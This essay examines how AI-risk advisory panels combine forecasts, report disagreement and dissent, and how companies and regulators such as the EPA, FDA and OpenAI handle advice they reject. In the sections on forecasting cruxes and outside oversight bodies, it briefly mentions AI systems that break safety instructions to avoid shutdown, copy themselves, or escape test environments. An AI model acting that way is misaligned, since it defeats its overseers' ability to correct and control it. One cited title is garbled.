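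There is a case for each average. The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks one camp is right but doesn't know which, and who considers each member equally likely to be right. But high estimates dominate it. If one of the four worried members moved from 10% to 50%, the mean would nearly double to 8.9%. The geometric mean gives a tenfold difference the same weight wherever it occurs, so very low estimates pull it down. If one member moved from 0.1% to 0.001%, it would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. One extreme answer, high or low, has little effect on the median, which is useful when one member is a crank. But in a panel split into two camps, the median reflects only the larger camp's view.

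No member of this panel believes the probability is 4.5% or 0.8%. The panel's most informative option is to publish all nine estimates, with each camp's reasons. If the decision-maker insists on one figure, the panel should choose the formula before anyone submits an estimate, so that nobody can choose it for the result it gives.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Voting can also cause a stranger problem. For example, three panel members must advise a company on a model, and they agree that the company should withhold it if it gives dangerous help and the safeguards are inadequate.

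| Member | The model gives dangerous help | The safeguards are inadequate | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel contradicts itself even though each member is consistent. It accepts each premise by two votes to one, accepts the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion, and yet rejects the conclusion by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

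Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure for combining opinions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members alike, and decides every statement by the same method, looking only at members' opinions on that statement. A panel therefore has to give something up, and the natural choice is a separate vote on the conclusion.

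Whether the panel gains or loses by this depends on which errors it wants to avoid. The table shows how often the panel would withhold the model under each procedure if each of its three members judged each statement correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| What is actually true | Vote on the two premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements | 61% | 49% |
| Only one statement | 17% | 11% |
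| Neither statement | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the premises catches more of the dangerous models but also blocks more of the acceptable ones. Choosing a voting procedure therefore requires judging which error is worse, and here it is usually worse to miss a dangerous model.

A panel should therefore vote on each premise separately and publish the counts, so that the decision-maker gets reasons as well as a result. The decision-maker should settle beforehand what follows if both premises are true, since that rule depends on how much risk is acceptable. If the company later improves its safeguards, only the second premise needs a new vote.

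Premise voting may lead the panel to recommend something that most of its members oppose, as it would here. Member B, foreseeing this, might vote against the first premise despite believing it, though published reasons would make that harder to get away with. The procedure also assumes that the premises cover everything relevant. If B's real objection is that rival models already give the same help, the panel should add that as a third premise and vote on it.

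### How far argument narrows disagreement about AI risk

The invented panel's two camps resemble real ones. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which the institute published in 2024, describes 11 sceptics and 11 worriers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in the field. The worriers were all experts in the field, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

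The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. They also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds the most and would mostly be known by 2030.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard during the project.

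Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the answer to a top crux would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

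The two groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought AI was very likely to outperform people in most economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worriers. But the median worrier expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Worriers pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

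The groups nearly agreed on a broader question. When asked how likely extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being was within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worriers 40%. A chair who asked only this question would have reported rough agreement, even though the same people seemed irreconcilable on the narrower question about 2100. A panel on AI should probably ask both questions.

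These figures don't show that experts never persuade each other. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, and an ordinary panel would include more undecided members. The figures are also more than three years old. The sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would, and the UN panel's July 2026 report describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

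The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a much larger panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel that publishes only its members' best estimates therefore leaves out much of their uncertainty, which is a good reason to collect their lowest and highest plausible values too.

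In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members of this panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the groups in nine months. They weren't debating each other in a structured way, so events may have changed their forecasts more than argument did, although a question about impact is easier to agree on than one about extinction.

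The next survey, from May and June 2026, covered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about how fast AI develops up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

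Two experts could accept every number in this table and still give very different overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress. Conditional questions like these let a panel separate disagreement about how fast the technology will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it is. Some disagreement about the dangers remained, with forecasters divided over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

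Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In a discussion of *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to be fairly close on biological and cyber risks from AI. A panel on pathogens may therefore find it easier to agree than one on extinction.

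Past accuracy gives a panel little reason to trust superforecasters over experts, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the institute's July analysis, which found that AI forecasters now match the superforecasters too. A panel could use an AI forecaster as a cheap extra opinion on short-term questions, but these systems run on the same language models that an AI safety panel might be judging.

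The wording of a survey question can lead to errors in reporting the results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first account of its LEAP panel's results after a reader pointed out an error, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked members to predict what panellists would later judge, which is slightly different from asking what will happen. An advisory panel should print the exact question beside every estimate.

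Estimates also need dates, because they can quickly become outdated. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

### Calibrated words

Most readers of a panel's report want words as well as numbers. The UN's climate panel ties its words to fixed probability ranges so that two authors don't use the same word for different probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The panel rates confidence separately, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, so an author can say that a risk looks small but that the evidence is poor.

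The scale works less well for rare disasters. All nine members of the invented panel could sign a statement that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" even if their estimates differed a hundredfold, because 0.1% and 10% both fall within that range. An AI panel would need finer steps at the bottom of the scale, with the numbers printed next to the words. Even the existing scale would improve on the UN AI panel's executive summary, which warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to adopt calibrated language and to say how much agreement it counts as consensus.

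CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two numbers, because ignorance matters more than chance in AI risk. Suppose a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because four faces could have one. A panel could report how strongly the evidence supports a danger and how far it fails to rule one out. A company could see from a wide gap between the two that it needs to do more testing, which a single figure in the middle would not show. It would still not know what to do if it had to decide that day.

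### Minority reports and general disclaimers

The report of the 40-member UN AI panel includes a note that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The note protects members from defending sentences they dislike, which may have made it possible to finish in three months. But readers can't tell, for example, whether one member doubted a detail about farming or 15 members rejected the warning about losing control of AI.

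The note is also close to boilerplate, since *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an earlier UN advisory body, uses almost the same words. Both documents describe the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". But the earlier body called its report a "majority consensus", which makes it clearer that some members may have been outvoted.

The panel's list of evidence gaps is more useful. The panel explains, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. It also says that how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics is poorly understood. Governments can use these entries to decide what to find out. But the list doesn't show where the panel's members disagree, although the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements.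 The panel could easily fill this gap by asking all 40 members to mark each main finding as accepted, doubted or rejected, and publishing the totals.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a somewhat better rule for handling disagreement. Its writers should explain where and why experts in the wider community disagree, according to a UK government notice that summarises the procedures (*International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Contributors should work towards consensus, and the report can note dissenting views where differences persist. The word "can" leaves that choice to the people in charge of the text, so dissenters have no right to have their views included.

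A minority report gives dissenters that right. The physicist Richard Feynman did something similar in his famous appendix to the official report on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Averaging those figures would have hidden the most important fact about them, that the engineers thought the risk was far higher than the managers did.

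A member can threaten to write a minority report to win changes to the main text, and two dissenters with a well-written statement can look as weighty as the 38 people they disagree with. A panel can limit both problems by giving every member the same right to dissent and by printing how many people signed each view. Dissenters should also state which step they reject. In the pathogen example, four members might accept the test scores but think there are more attackers than the majority assumes, or they might accept the majority's estimate and find the risk intolerable. In the first case, they should name the evidence that would change their minds, as participants did when they looked for cruxes. In the second, they should say plainly that their objection is about values.

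### Turning a panel into an automated grader

A panel of ten people can't read a million chatbot conversations. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) propose using experts' judgements to build AI graders that can. All of them work at Forum AI, which builds such graders, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

The method starts with long interviews in which senior experts judge real AI outputs and explain their reasoning. Staff turn these explanations into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Engineers adjust an AI grader until it reproduces the resulting labels. When experts still differ for deep reasons, a larger group considers the case, and if that group can't agree, the majority decides.

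Goldfarb and colleagues have tested this only on how chatbots report news. Two experts who independently judged whether answers were politically neutral had an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching the final human labels. The experts' agreement on which way the biased answers leaned was 0.65, just below the project's minimum of 0.67.

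They also compared their grader of news sources with two that AI coding agents had built from a short description of the task. The expert-guided grader scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts on spotting poor sources, while the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the engineers had tuned the first grader to the experts' definitions, whereas the coding agents never saw any expert labels and had to invent their own. The comparison shows that a grader needs to know a panel's standards to apply them, but not whether those standards are good.

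That matters most when the standards depend on values. These standards treat a chatbot's refusal to argue for a political position on request as a failure of neutrality, though many reasonable people would call the refusal neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that others may draw the lines elsewhere, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. They also concede that giving each case a single label discards ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to preserve it in future work.

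Until they do, a grader of this kind hides disagreement, as the median does. A 5–4 decision among experts becomes a label, which the grader applies to every similar conversation as if all nine had agreed. Developers who train their models to score well would then spread the majority's view to millions of users. A better grader would predict how the panel would split and send close cases back to people.

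## What decision-makers owe to advice they reject

Even when a panel publishes nine estimates and the reasons behind them, the company or official who asked for the advice can usually decline to follow it. The rules they work under determine what they then owe the panel and the public, and these range from imposing no duty to requiring them to comply.

### From no reply to a binding ruling

| What the decision-maker owes | Example | Rule |
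|---|---|---|
| No reply | OpenAI's well-being council | The company keeps responsibility for its decisions and need not answer |
| A published reply | Britain's Climate Change Committee | The government must answer the committee's yearly progress report in Parliament by 15 October |
| Reasons for departing from the advice | The US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must explain any important difference between its proposal and the committee's recommendations |
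| No fixed response, but the advice can trigger formal powers | The EU Scientific Panel | After an alert, the Commission may investigate the developer |
| Compliance | Meta's Oversight Board | Meta must restore or remove a post as the Board decides, unless this could break the law |

Even when decision-makers don't have to respond to their advisers, the advisers can still persuade, resign or talk to reporters. But outsiders may never learn that a company rejected the advice, which is part of why OpenAI's dispute with its council over an "adult mode" for ChatGPT was so awkward.

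A duty to reply makes advice harder to ignore, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to respond to the points the Climate Change Committee raises. They can meet this requirement with a few paragraphs about existing policies.

The US Clean Air Act is more demanding because the EPA must explain why it rejects its science committee's advice, and a court can review the explanation. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 would protect public health. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012, six years after its original decision. The committee had no veto, but the EPA's duty to explain its decision gave the advice force.

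The EU's AI Act lets the Scientific Panel send an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 members if all 60 vote. One third of the members, or 20, can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. This lower threshold is sensible because a suspicious minority may need the developer's records to convince the other members, and a request for information does less damage than an alert.

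After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, test the model and, in a serious case, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It may also do nothing, though it could not then claim to have had no warning.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, but its recommendations about Meta's general policies, which affect billions of posts, aren't binding. Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

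### OpenAI's internal chain

At OpenAI, most of the formal advice on whether a new model is safe enough comes from inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a chain with four steps:

1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities. If it is capable enough to need special safeguards, they report on those too.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
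3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year at a time. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Nothing in the decision process requires leadership to give the group reasons for rejecting its advice.

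OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so some of them could tell if it was overridden. OpenAI gives the public its reasons for releasing a model but doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation too.

The board committee has much more power. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its members. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. These give the nonprofit that controls the company the power to halt a model's release, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private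 Gain, a group that had criticised the original plan. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) called another concession the most important. It bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also says that within a year the committee's chair must not sit on the for-profit company's board. Kolter, the chair, would still attend that board's meetings and receive all the safety and security information that directors get (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This arrangement is a stronger check than an outside panel's advice, though the committee can correct only the overrides it notices.

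OpenAI's written rules changed little in the first half of 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 document for the details of who decides. It commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, "as informed by" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That comes closer to a duty to give reasons, but OpenAI could satisfy it without mentioning that the group had disagreed. Advice from outside experts remains optional.

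Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment within its scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November document, says only that the group "may" review safety determinations. The new wording could be loose drafting, or it could mean that the group's review is no longer guaranteed.

The people who supply the group's evidence have also changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks.

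The framework's decision-making process gives the Preparedness team no formal role, so that process could survive the team's dissolution, but the advice might get worse. If different people study hacking and biology, the Safety Advisory Group may be the only body below the board that assesses a model as a whole, even though leadership can bypass it.

About a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI had to apply these rules to a model called Astra, when it determined on 7 August that the model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned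 run, but it allowed Astra work that met its new security requirements to continue.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company published some of the evidence, including that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Somebody had to judge that this refusal rate, together with the other safeguards, was good enough.

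Neither announcement mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The group may well have supported the release, but without one more sentence explaining the decision, nobody outside can tell whether leadership followed its advice, overrode it or decided without it.

### When is an override justified?

There is a good case for letting decision-makers reject advice. Voters can remove a government and a court can hold a company liable, but a panel whose members return to their universities is hard to hold accountable. Panels are also sometimes wrong, and decision-makers have to weigh things that the panel never looked at. A panel that studies only how a model could help attackers has no reason to count what hospitals or software developers would lose if the company withheld it.

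The main argument against overriding a panel is that the decision-maker's other concerns are often the pressures the panel was meant to counteract. An election or a product launch can make a weak objection to the evidence look convincing. Experts also have less reason to spend months on advice if they expect the decision-maker to ignore it.

Accountability is a weaker justification for overriding expert advice in a company than in a government. A minister answers, however imperfectly, to the people a bad decision would harm, whereas a chief executive answers mostly to directors and investors. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no say in the company. Companies can still be right to reject advice, but they usually have to explain their decisions less fully than ministers do, and they should have to explain them more fully.

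A legislature can also limit the reasons a decision-maker may give for rejecting advice. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets national air quality limits. An EPA administrator who rejects the science committee's advice therefore can't defend the decision by saying that the committee ignored economic costs.

Arguably, decision-makers may reject a panel's values but should defer to it on the facts. Applying this rule would require knowing which of the two they rejected, as the earlier arithmetic on releasing a model shows. Suppose a panel puts the probability of serious harm at 5%, thinks a wrong release would be 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, and so recommends withholding any model whose probability of harm exceeds 1%. The company releases the model anyway. It could accept the 5% but disagree with the panel's values,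 judging a wrong release to be less than 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. Or it could share the panel's view of the stakes but believe the probability is below 1%, which is a factual claim that it should be able to support with evidence.

A company that says only that it "took a range of factors into account" has avoided saying which of the two defences it believes. It should have to choose, because they need different evidence and different people can challenge them.

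A dispute over ozone shows that the distinction between scientific findings and policy judgments can work in practice, but only if the panel makes clear which parts of its advice are which. In 2008 the EPA set its ozone limit at 0.075 parts per million, although its science committee had unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's limit for protecting health. The court said the EPA would have needed a much better explanation if the committee had reached a scientific conclusion that ozone was likely to cause harm at 0.070. But the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation rested on science and how much on its own view of how cautious to be. The court held that the choice belonged to the EPA where the evidence didn't establish a single level.

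A panel has a practical reason to separate its findings from its recommendations. If it mixes them, a decision-maker can treat both as matters of opinion.

However, Douglas's argument about inductive risk implies that a panel's 5% may already contain choices about how to grade borderline results. A company that thinks the graders were too strict is therefore disputing a fact and a value at once. It could reasonably ask the panel to recalculate under looser rules, but it shouldn't replace the panel's figure with its own.

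### How often the FDA overrides its committees

The FDA provides unusually good evidence on overrides because its regular committees vote on specific questions and the agency then makes a public decision, which does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that the agency acted in line with 88% of votes from 2010 to 2021. The results were lopsided for votes on whether to approve a new drug.

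| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA followed the vote | FDA departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 97% | 3%, by not approving |
| Unfavourable | 67% | 33%, by approving |

When the FDA departed from an advisory committee's vote on a new drug, it was much more likely to approve a drug the committee had opposed than to block one the committee had supported.

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *The Milbank Quarterly*, found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those disagreements. The two studies cover different years, and agreement is hard to define. For example, an agency that approves a drug but adds a warning the committee didn't ask for has partly followed the advice but has also been stricter.

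If a committee votes against a drug and the FDA rejects it, the company may still win approval two years later with a better trial. A researcher who counts only the final result would record an override, even though the FDA had followed the committee's advice. Some of the 33% are probably cases like this rather than troubling overrides.

Neither study can show whether the FDA or its committees were right. FDA staff read the full application, often over many months, while committee members have briefing documents and a day or two of discussion, so the agency may sometimes know better. But the FDA is clearly more likely to overrule a committee's "no" than a "yes", even though it makes no profit from approving drugs.

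### Aducanumab

The best-known recent override concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After analysing more data, the company said patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no such benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA's own statisticians also opposed approval.

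The agency approved aducanumab in June 2021 on a different basis, the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company runs another trial afterwards. The committee had never voted on whether amyloid was such a marker, and an FDA official had told the meeting that the agency was not using it as one.

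Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote the study of FDA votes from 2010 to 2021.

Part of this disagreement was about values. Someone with a fatal disease and no good treatment might reasonably accept a drug on weak evidence, and patient groups had urged the FDA to approve it. The agency was entitled to give that willingness more weight than the committee did. But whether clearing amyloid slows the disease was a factual question, and a committee of neurologists and statisticians was well placed to discuss it. The FDA changed its grounds after the vote and so avoided hearing what its advisers thought of the argument it relied on, though it could have called them back for another meeting.

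Within weeks of approving the drug, the FDA narrowed its label to patients with mild disease. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against approval in December 2021, and in 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, which left the benefit unconfirmed.

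Two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed patients' decline modestly in large trials, and the FDA's committee unanimously supported both. These results make it more plausible that amyloid was a reasonable marker for the FDA to rely on, but they don't show that aducanumab worked or that the committee misread the evidence it had in 2020.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

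In 2009 there was a bitter argument in Britain about what advisers may say after a government rejects their advice. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult the council before changing a drug's legal class, which determines the penalties for possessing or selling it, but they don't have to follow the council's advice.

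In 2008 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the lowest. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to class B, arguing that the government should err on the side of caution while there was doubt about the effects of stronger strains on young people's mental health. In 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and Smith refused.

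Smith's reasoning on cannabis is a clear example of inductive risk. She could accept much of the council's account of the evidence and still think it worse to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it. Critics could answer that she left out the harm of overestimating it, since a higher class also exposes more people to prison. Either way, ministers are supposed to make this sort of judgment, and she gave a reason for hers.

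Nutt kept arguing in public. In a January 2009 article he compared ecstasy with horse riding, estimating that riding caused serious harm about once in every 350 outings and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 uses. In October a research centre published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, told him to resign, writing that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

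Johnson had a point, because people who hear the chair of an official council attack the law may not know whether he speaks for himself, the council or the government. But the government had already overridden the council's advice on both drugs. The dismissal went further by punishing an academic for telling the public what he thought the evidence showed, and other advisers could reasonably expect the same treatment. Dismissing a whole committee, as Kennedy did with the US vaccine advisers, gives other advisers a stronger warning.

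The government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. An earlier draft had said that ministers and advisers should work together to reach "a shared position", and scientists objected that this would oblige them to agree. The final version dropped the phrase. It gives both sides duties:

- Advisers may publish their research and talk about their advice in public, even when it conflicts with government policy, but should make clear in what capacity they are speaking.
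- Advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to weigh other things besides science.
- Ministers should explain their reasons publicly, especially when a decision goes against scientific advice, and should represent the evidence accurately.
- A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before making the final decision.
- Neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

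The last of these is vague enough that a minister could still use it against an outspoken adviser. The principles also can't be enforced in court, unlike the Clean Air Act's duty to explain.

The principles did not stop the government from overriding advice. In 2023 the same council advised against banning possession of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the main drugs law. The government put it in class C anyway, citing antisocial behaviour as well as health. The council's chair stayed in post and its advice remained public, so anyone could compare the two positions. AI companies could adopt nearly all of these principles without giving up any power to decide. The protection for advisers who speak publicly would matter most, because a company can use a confidentiality agreement to prevent the kind of public argument Nutt had.

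### Should an outside body be able to bind AI companies?

Yoshino and Lemos think explanations are not enough. Drawing on their experience on Meta's Oversight Board, they argue that AI companies need outside bodies that can make some binding decisions. They consider legislation essential but too slow to keep up with each new generation of the technology.

Under one proposal, an oversight body would publish reasoned decisions on whether a company is living up to its stated values, judged against standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. International human rights law could supply some of these standards. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The body would separate its binding decisions from its recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

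Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative, but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders retain poorly understood powers to override it. Even when a body has great authority on paper, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it uses that authority.

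The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure doesn't separate full adoption from partial, or major changes from minor ones, so Meta could reach it by accepting many small requests and rejecting the few that would cost it money.

The strongest objection to copying Meta's Oversight Board is that its binding power covers the wrong kind of decision. Ruling on a single post is a small decision that somebody can later reverse. Releasing a powerful AI model is more like changing a general policy, and Meta kept the final say over its policies. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. A company that copied the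 Board exactly might let outsiders decide what a chatbot should have said to one user while keeping every decision about what to build and release.

Such a body would also be hard to hold accountable. Its unelected members would decide how much danger the public should accept, and a company could use their ruling to escape responsibility. The Oversight Board faced this problem in 2021, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and referred the case to it. The Board upheld the suspension but refused to choose its length. It told Facebook to set a clear penalty itself and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities.

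Speed is a lesser objection. The Board can take up to 90 days over an ordinary case, though it can decide an urgent one in as little as 48 hours. Both are too slow when an AI agent is breaking out of its test environment, so employees have to handle that kind of emergency. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. An outside body could have more time to consider a release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, which would have been long enough for such a body to hear the case.

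Yoshino and Lemos concede that their Board is a work in progress and that content moderation differs from AI governance. They maintain that both raise the same problem of how to constrain private companies with great power over the public. They are right about the problem, but their evidence supports a narrower power than their argument suggests. An outside body could have the right to delay a release for a fixed period while the company answers its objections in public, but not to order a release or block one permanently. The harm from a mistaken delay would be limited, and the company would remain answerable for the final decision. OpenAI's nonprofit already holds a stronger power, since it can halt a release outright, so a veto is evidently compatible with running an AI company. It would be harder to give even a temporary veto to people the company didn't choose.

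## Company panels that were overruled or dissolved

OpenAI, Google and Axon, which makes police equipment, each chose a panel of outsiders to advise on AI, and none of the panels had a veto. OpenAI told its council in January 2026 that it was going ahead with a product the council opposed. Axon announced a flying Taser a few weeks after its advisory board had voted against testing a more limited version. Google dissolved its council before the first meeting.

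### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic chat

OpenAI described the job of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI before it named the members. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the council would help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards, and would advise on product, research and policy decisions. The founding announcement that October added regular check-ins and recurring meetings. Neither document requires OpenAI to consult the council before a launch or make the council's advice public, and neither gives the council a right to publish.

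The eight founding members came mostly from psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. Oddly, none specialized in suicide prevention. A month earlier, more than 40 experts had urged OpenAI to involve people with that experience, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), and a lawsuit had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI also consults a separate network of clinicians that includes crisis specialists, but they mainly shape and test ChatGPT's responses, so the company had less reason to ask them whether a product should exist at all.

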